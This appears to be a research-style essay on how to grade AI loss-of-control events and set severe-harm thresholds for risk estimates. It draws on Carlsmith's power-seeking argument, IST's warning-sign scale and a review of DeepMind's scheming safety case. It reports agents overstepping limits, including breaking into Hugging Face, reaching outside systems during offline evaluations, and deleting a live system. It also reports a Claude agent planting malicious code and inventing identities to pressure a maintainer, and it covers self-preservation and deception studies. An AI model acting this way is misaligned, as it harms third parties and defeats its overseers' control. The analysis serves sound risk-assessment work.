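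Switching off the AI system may not stop the harm it has already started. In one of the pandemic scenarios, the system releases a contagious and lethal virus. Shutting the system down would prevent further attacks, but the virus would keep spreading during the months or years needed to test and manufacture a vaccine.

Persistence also differs from irreversibility. An agent that erases the only copy of a family's photographs and then stops has done permanent damage, but the event is over. An AI system could cut off a city's power every night for a month and cause only damage that engineers could repair.

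Using one estimate for both axes loses most of this information. All 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line, so the graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent or severe but brief. The two scores would probably differ for the email assistant, although Stix and colleagues believe they would be roughly equal for these scenarios. In that story, by Critch and Russell, a writing tool gradually makes people anxious and quick to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues estimate the harm at $6.3 billion, the cost of treating an extra 1% of American adults for anxiety for one year. The scenario therefore has the second-lowest persistence score of the 12, although the harm is dangerous mainly because it lasts so long.

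### Two official definitions

Stix and colleagues focused mainly on two definitions that many experts had helped write, which differ on whether the loss of control must be lasting. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice refers to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code more fully, showing that it names misalignment as one possible source of the risk, alongside others such as deception and self-replication, but does not make misalignment a condition.

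The table applies both definitions literally. The entries for the July intrusion are inferences from the published facts.

| Event | EU Code | International AI Safety Report (2025) | Apollo's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator makes an unwanted purchase | Yes | No | Deviation |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | No, because Hugging Face cut off their access | Deviation, unless losses exceeded $1.4 billion |
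| CyberChain Reaction | Yes | Yes, because there is no clear path back, although people eventually find one | Bounded |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Strict |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include the first row. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and one unwanted purchase meets neither condition. This argument is good. Their other argument, that none of the scenarios whose cost they estimated was so minor, is weaker because people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe an unwanted purchase.

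Writers also disagree about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues report that most treat it as a hazardous state that may lead to harm, while one counts it as a psychological harm whatever happens next. If a power company discovered that it could not shut down the AI system running its grid, but the lights stayed on, the event would be a hazard under the majority view and an incident under the other. The majority view is more useful for a register, because it keeps warnings like this one out of the count of harms.

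### The July and August incidents at level 2

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) grades how close a loss of control is, before a disaster occurs. Its scale uses seven warning signs: deception, manipulation, scheming, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Level 2 covers isolated incidents, and the levels above it are as follows.

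| Level | What IST looks for |
|---|---|
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different uses, two or more signs in the same system, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Failed control mechanisms and harm at scale, or a system successfully pursuing misaligned objectives with effects that cascade through other systems |

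IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) placed three recent disclosures at level 2. One was the July intrusion. In another, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet connection. The third came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing agents' hacking ability with internet access allowed. During the testing, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute found no evidence of harm.

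IST chose level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and had one sign in common, unauthorised acquisition of resources. But IST identified two signs in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one, where deception and manipulation were also present. By the wording of IST's table, two signs in one system are enough for level 3. Three signs in a single case could point to level 4, although the table is unclear about whether the other features listed with them are also required.

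In IST's *Q&A* (2026), one of the scale's authors instead distinguishes level 4 from level 3 by whether the situation can be reversed. By that test, the British case falls well short of level 4, because one person's refusal defeated the attempt. Reversibility is close to Apollo's idea of persistence, and it seems a better guide to danger than counting signs. An agent that showed three signs could stop when somebody closed its session, while an agent that showed only one could prove impossible to remove.

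IST was right to reject level 1, which covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations. The case for level 1 is that all three disclosures involved evaluations in which the testers had switched off some safeguards, but an evaluation is not well controlled if it reaches strangers' computers.

### What a dollar figure leaves out

Stix and colleagues concede that money may not be the perfect proxy, and their treatment of deaths shows why. For one of the pandemics and part of their extinction estimate, they follow a 2004 calculation that values a life at $50,000. At that value, an event that did no other damage would have to kill 28,000 people to leave the deviation band, which is supposed to contain "some harm or inconvenience". At $10 million a life, closer to the figures American regulators use, 140 deaths would be enough. The low value also produces odd results at the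 top of the scale, where two billion deaths cost $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's economic output.

Freedom is even harder to value in money. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain, yet they describe their upper boundary as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. This could happen while everyone was alive and well fed. If AI systems ran a prosperous economy and people could never again change how they were governed, the economic cost might be zero or even negative, so a scale based on cost would put this outcome in its lowest band or leave it out.

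The estimates for the bounded scenarios are mostly guesses about how bad an imagined event would be. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of CyberChain Reaction by averaging the costs of two imagined hurricanes that strike the whole United States, one as hard as Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey ($1.28 trillion) and one as hard as Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico ($25.4 trillion). Their estimates for two pandemic scenarios differ by a factor of eight because of a few words in the descriptions. In one, the world is thrown "into chaos", which they matched to the cost of COVID-19. In the other, a significant number of people could die, which they took to mean 25% to 35% of humanity.

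These errors matter less because the bands are so wide. CyberChain Reaction would fall in the bounded band at either cost. The width is a bigger problem at the bottom of the scale, where the deviation band probably contains almost everything AI agents have done so far. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes how an Amazon coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing the 13-hour outage mentioned earlier. Unless that outage cost more than $1.4 billion, it belongs in the same band as the unwanted purchase.

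Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control and set them aside for the rest of their report, though they accept that some could be early warnings of something worse. Finding those warnings would require dividing deviations further, preferably by how long they lasted, because a small event that took a week to stop may be more worrying than an expensive one that ended at once.

### Evidence for the severe scenarios

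Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no real-world loss-of-control incident had been confirmed. The case for the upper two bands therefore rests on theory and on experiments on the abilities a system would need. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties. It considered only cases in which an AI system actively seeks power, which leaves out the gradual surrender of decisions to machines.

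Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it measured all of it, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. A study that failed on any of these counted as "speculative". A study with mostly cautious ratings could support rating a property only "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found. The overall verdict on loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and not the probability.

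The properties that would make an event persistent have some of the weakest evidence. An AI system that survives attempts to remove it, as in CyberChain Reaction, would probably need to resist shutdown and might need to copy itself. Uuk and colleagues rated autonomous replication "speculative" because one study found evidence for it and another found that models still fell short. Neither showed a model keeping itself running against realistic obstacles. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" based on two studies. One placed 16 models in an invented crisis where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

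Strategic deception had the broadest support, with six of seven assessments pointing towards it, but most experiments prompted or strongly guided the model. The British case partly fills this gap because the agent tried to deceive a real stranger without specific prompting. It came too late for the review, which covers systems available up to mid-2025. The case adds no evidence on replication, however, and an agent would need far more than the ability to fool a maintainer to prevent anyone from switching it off.

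Better experiments may not settle the matter, because responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, as Uuk and colleagues point out. Uuk and colleagues also warn that people might be unable to detect the worst events, trace them to an AI system or recover from them. No incident register will ever include a case of human extinction, but incident reports can improve estimates of deviations and perhaps of smaller bounded events.

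## Setting a threshold of severe harm for a risk estimate

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so forecasters can't estimate the risk of one by counting past cases. They have to work from arguments or from smaller events, and either way they must decide how much harm counts. Two people with identical beliefs about AI can report very different risks if one sets the threshold at a billion dollars of damage and the other at the end of human control over the future.

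### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. They are the "powerful agents" in the table, which lists his original probabilities from April 2021. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product.

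| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build powerful agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
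| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith's argument has separate premises for misalignment, damage and disempowerment. The third premise concerns only what kind of system is easy to build, and it could be true without anyone being hurt. The fourth adds a very large loss, and the fifth adds the end of human control. A forecaster who shared all of Carlsmith's beliefs but set the threshold for severe harm at $1 trillion in damage would report a risk of about 14%, two and a half times the figure for disempowerment. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas. He thinks the world would be in a dire position after such losses, but that people might still contain the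 problem.

The trillion dollars is the total damage from all such failures, whereas California's law sets its threshold for a single incident. If misaligned agents caused 200,000 incidents of $10 million each, the damage would total $2 trillion, twice the fourth premise's threshold, but no single incident would be large enough to count as catastrophic under California's law.

The estimate also leaves out misaligned conduct that does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. He calls this misaligned and possibly quite harmful, but not a threat to the whole future. If patients died in a hospital in the town without power, this would be an AI adverse event, but it would not count toward his 5% estimate. A commenter on *Draft report on existential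 risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's work, warned that a narrow category lowers the estimate and can give readers a false sense of security, and suggested also giving estimates for broader categories.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new probabilities for the six premises, so readers cannot tell which beliefs had changed. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would have been enough on its own. His original estimate was also unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

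### The objection to multiplying

Critics object that splitting a prediction into many steps tends to lower the estimated probability. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Suppose a cautious forecaster never gives any premise more than 90%, even when it is almost certain. Six premises at 90% multiply to 53%, and three multiply to 73%, so the estimate depends partly on how many premises someone splits the argument into.

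Forecasters may also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. By the time the fifth premise applies, misaligned agents have already done a trillion dollars of damage and the world's safeguards have failed repeatedly. A forecaster who pictures today's institutions responding will probably give that premise too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if someone built powerful agents out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two.

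*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's argument lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could list what must go right for the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this to an objection by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as having many alternative routes. Suppose that safety requires researchers to find a way to align powerful agents, companies to adopt it, and governments to stop anyone who refuses. If each step has an 80% chance of success, given the ones before, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Modest doubts about each step produce a high risk estimate under this framing and a low one under Carlsmith's.

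Carlsmith tried to guard against these biases by restating the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This again gives about 5%. The matching result is weak reassurance because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between versions. Someone who gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95% would get 77%. His better reply is that a short argument can hide steps that all have to happen.

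The objection is a good reason to distrust the 5%, and Carlsmith himself says readers should hold the numbers very lightly. But it weakens the comparison between thresholds less, because errors in the first four premises change the 14% and the 5.4% by the same factor. The ratio between them depends only on the fifth premise.

### A safety case that did not define severe harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines that safety case using methods from older safety-critical industries.

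DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it). According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. If both claims are true, the model could not have caused severe harm even if it was misaligned. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require proof of the model's goals.

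The first claim can be true for one size of loss and false for another. Suppose an agent can edit a company's billing software. It could lose the company $1 million without much stealth, by making one bad change that a tired reviewer approves. It would probably have to work undetected across many systems for a long time to cause $100 billion of damage. The safety case does not specify what size of loss it rules out, so a reader cannot tell whether the claim is modest or extraordinary. The claim would also be hard to disprove, because DeepMind could reply after any loss that the harm was not severe.

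A reader also can't tell how strong the evidence needs to be. Most companies could tolerate a 1% chance of losing $1 million, but nobody should accept the same chance of losing $1 trillion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had a similar problem with exposure, because the safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Some of those employees maintain software that billions of people use.

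The safety case's examples of severe harm are persuasion, self-proliferation and cyberoffence, which describe what a model might do rather than how much damage it causes. In their separate paper on technical safety, Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. They do not consider a fatal crash by a self-driving car severe, because human drivers cause fatal crashes all the time, so the Tempe crash would not count. Oddly, this test also means that if AI agents began to cause a billion-dollar outage every month, such outages would stop being severe.

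Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to make clear what scale of harm its argument covers. This is reasonable, because a company can specify the losses it claims to have ruled out without deciding for society which losses are tolerable.

To continue their review, they had to choose a threshold themselves. They consulted New York's RAISE Act, which has the same threshold as California's law, and a risk scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, on which severe harm means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of economic damage. They settled on more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. (Their main text gives "100–1000 deaths", which would exclude an event that killed 5,000 people, but their appendix gives no upper limit.)

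The reviewers then looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without unusual stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The reviewers call both cases especially clear, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half of their own $1 billion threshold, which shows how easily the meaning of "severe" can drift, even among people who have just defined it. The CrowdStrike case alone is still enough to cast doubt on DeepMind's premise.

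These criticisms matter most if DeepMind used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues could not tell whether it did or whether the document was exploratory research. They also commend DeepMind for publishing an argument that outsiders could inspect.

### Thresholds and dollars per death

Other thresholds differ widely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy the company uses to decide which capabilities need stronger safeguards, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) grades harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Its method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate how likely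 each chain of failures is and how much damage it would do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated AI risks on a five-level scale whose highest level is "catastrophic".

Most of these thresholds pair a number of people with an amount of money, and an event meets the threshold if it exceeds either one. The last column of the table divides the amount of money by the number of people.

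| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, severe harm | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |
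| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 4 of 6 | 40,000 deaths | $40 billion | $1 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest ratio is about a thousand times the lowest. Carlsmith's $1 trillion has no matching number of deaths. Using the ratios in the table, it would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths at OpenAI's ratio, 50,000 at California's and 10 million at the expert study's.

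The ratios may not reflect views about the value of a life. A legislature might separately choose a number of deaths that would shock the public and a large, easily remembered sum of money. SB 53 treats a serious injury like a death, so its ratio for deaths alone would be higher. The law also counts only property damage, whereas most of the cost of an outage like CrowdStrike's may be lost business. OpenAI's wording is so loose that its ratio could be several times higher or lower than $100 million.

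Some of the variation looks accidental. On the scale that Wisakanto and colleagues use, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all imply roughly $10 million per death, but level 4 implies a tenth of that, so its $40 billion may be a misprint for $400 billion. In the expert study, the ratio changes from level to level. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm extends up to a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death at the top. The financial bands also leave a gap between $10 billion, where severe harm stops, and $100 billion, above which catastrophic harm starts.

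The experts in the study gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if current practices continue. Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That sum is less than 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, and a risk such as rising unemployment could cost that much without killing anyone, so the result is compatible with a much lower probability that any of these risks kills a million people. The study also warns that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, that the anchors at each level may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move some risks across the 10% line.

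Thresholds joined by "or" also miss events that combine the two kinds of harm. If an AI system's failure killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property, the event would fall just short of both halves of California's threshold. But if each death counted as $20 million, the ratio the threshold implies, the total would be $1.8 billion, nearly twice the $1 billion limit.

### A thousand episodes and no catastrophe

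A forecaster who prefers evidence about past conduct to a chain of premises can split the risk into two parts:

$$R(T) = \lambda \times P(L > T \mid \text{misaligned conduct})$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of episodes of misaligned conduct per year, $L$ is the harm that an episode contributes to, and $T$ is the threshold. $R(T)$ is the forecaster's expected number of events above the threshold per year.

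Suppose an assessor has investigated 1,000 episodes from the past year. Forty of them caused some financial loss, and the largest loss was $30 million. Use of the agents is about to double, so the assessor expects 2,000 episodes next year. These numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Past episodes above it | Chance per episode | Expected events next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 40 | 4% | 80 |
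| $10,000 | 27 | 2.7% | 54 |
| $100,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 18 |
| $1 million | 3 | 0.3% | 6 |
| $10 million | 1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| $1 billion | 0 | Between 0 and about 0.3% | Between 0 and about 6 |

The agents' conduct is identical in every row, but an assessor could count 80 adverse events a year or only 2, depending on where they set the threshold for severe harm.

The bottom row needs more care because the data contain no event of that size. It would be wrong to conclude that the chance is zero. If the true chance per episode is $p$, and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no such event in 1,000 episodes is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

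$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.003$$

If the chance of a billion-dollar event were higher than about 3 in 1,000 per episode, a record of 1,000 episodes without one would have been surprising. For any large number of episodes $n$, this upper bound is roughly $3/n$. The 3-in-1,000 bound allows up to six such events in next year's 2,000 episodes. The true number could be far lower, but we cannot establish that from the 1,000 episodes alone.

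The calculation gives the same bound for a $1 trillion loss or for human extinction, because those didn't happen in the 1,000 episodes either. An assessor would need about three million episodes without such an event to show from experience alone that its chance was below one in a million.

Adding trivial episodes does not lower the overall risk estimate. If the assessor relaxed the definition of misaligned conduct and found another 9,000 harmless cases from the same year, the bound on the chance per episode would fall to 3 in 10,000. But next year's expected episodes would rise from 2,000 to 20,000, so the bound on billion-dollar events would still be six. A low chance of harm per episode is therefore reassuring only when reported with the number of episodes.

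The assumption of independence can also fail. About 700 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, but they exchanged messages and followed one another's example, so counting them as 700 separate tests of how much damage a misaligned agent does would greatly exaggerate the evidence. If the 1,000 hypothetical episodes came from only 50 separate chains of events, the assessor would have 50 independent observations, and the upper bound would be about 6% per chain.

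### A curve in place of a cut-off

The invented table as a whole gives more information than any single row. If we plot the expected number of events against the threshold, the curve falls as the threshold rises because large losses are rarer than small ones, and how steeply it falls matters as much as its height.

Suppose a popular agent that tidies office files causes 20 losses above $1 million a year, but a loss above $1 billion only once in a thousand years. A specialised agent that runs power stations causes two losses above $1 million a year and one above $1 billion every ten years. A regulator using a threshold of $1 million would rate the office agent ten times as dangerous, while a regulator using $1 billion would rate the power station agent a hundred times as dangerous. Each would be right for their own threshold, but they would need the curves to see why they disagreed.

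A curve can also show where most of the damage is likely to come from. Above $10,000 in the invented table, events become three times rarer but ten times larger with each tenfold increase in the threshold, so each step adds more than three times as much expected damage as the one before. If that pattern continued beyond the data, most of the expected damage would come from events that nobody had yet seen. The agents would cause a billion-dollar loss about once every four or five years and a trillion-dollar loss about once every 120 years.

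Such an extrapolation could easily be wrong. An agent that can only edit one company's files may be unable to lose more than the company is worth, in which case the curve would drop sharply at some point. The curve could also flatten if a few agents had access to something much more dangerous, such as a power grid. But plotting the curve lets other people see the assumption and argue about it. If a report states only that there were no severe events, readers can't tell whether the largest loss was $30 million or $950 million.

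*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales for similar reasons. Its examples run from ten deaths to ten million and from $1 million to many billions of dollars. The bands at the bottom are narrow, such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. An assessor can draw separate curves for deaths and money to avoid assigning a dollar value to each death.

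For events with little or no history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose broad bands for both severity and likelihood, because an exact probability would be falsely precise. Assessors must also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. When team members disagree, the procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate. This is a sensible precaution for a company deciding on safeguards, but it makes the result deliberately cautious. The result is therefore not directly comparable with an average of expert opinions, such as the one in the study of 272 experts.

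Carlsmith's running product can be read as giving two points on a curve like this, 14% at $1 trillion and about 5% at the loss of human power. Those points are one person's judgement, while the invented curve is based on counted losses, and we can't use either method to check the other until the data include much larger losses.

### When past episodes are a poor guide

Both parts of the formula can change as AI systems become more capable, possibly in opposite directions. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave in ways that people notice and correct, which he calls warning shots. A more capable system can better predict which behaviour people will detect, so it may behave well when misbehaviour would be caught, even if its objectives have not improved.

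Suppose that agents commit 1,000 detected episodes of misaligned conduct in one year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a billion-dollar loss. The expected number of such losses is 0.1. Three years later, agents commit only 200 detected episodes, but they are more competent, so each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss. The expected number is now 0.2, so the risk has doubled even though detected misconduct has fallen by 80%. Both estimates leave out undetected episodes. An assessor who multiplied the new count by the old chance of harm would get 0.02, a tenth of the correct figure.

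Attempts to fix a model can also make the record misleading. If a developer penalises a model for lying during training, the model may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer can detect. Fewer lies would be recorded, and the developer might conclude that the earlier ones came from a lack of intelligence rather than a wrong objective.

The mix of harms may also change. Wisakanto and colleagues expect larger losses from systems that competently do something people do not want than from systems that make mistakes. If most of the losses in today's records come from agents that run a delete command in the wrong place, a curve fitted to them describes mistakes and may be little help in estimating how much damage a capable agent would do on purpose. An AI system might find and exploit weaknesses that its designers had not considered, which would make its failure rate harder to estimate than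 that of a machine such as a pump.

DeepMind's safety case partly allows for this by limiting its claim to models released within about four months. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not tie this period to any measurable change in capability. They also point out that the argument depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and so do the planning and creativity that stealth requires.

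Responses to early failures could reduce the risk. Carlsmith thinks a frightening incident might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. More capable agents should also make fewer simple mistakes. An assessor who forecasts 2030 by fitting a curve to the episodes of 2026 is assuming, for no particular reason, that these improvements will cancel out the growth in what agents can do and in what people allow them to control.
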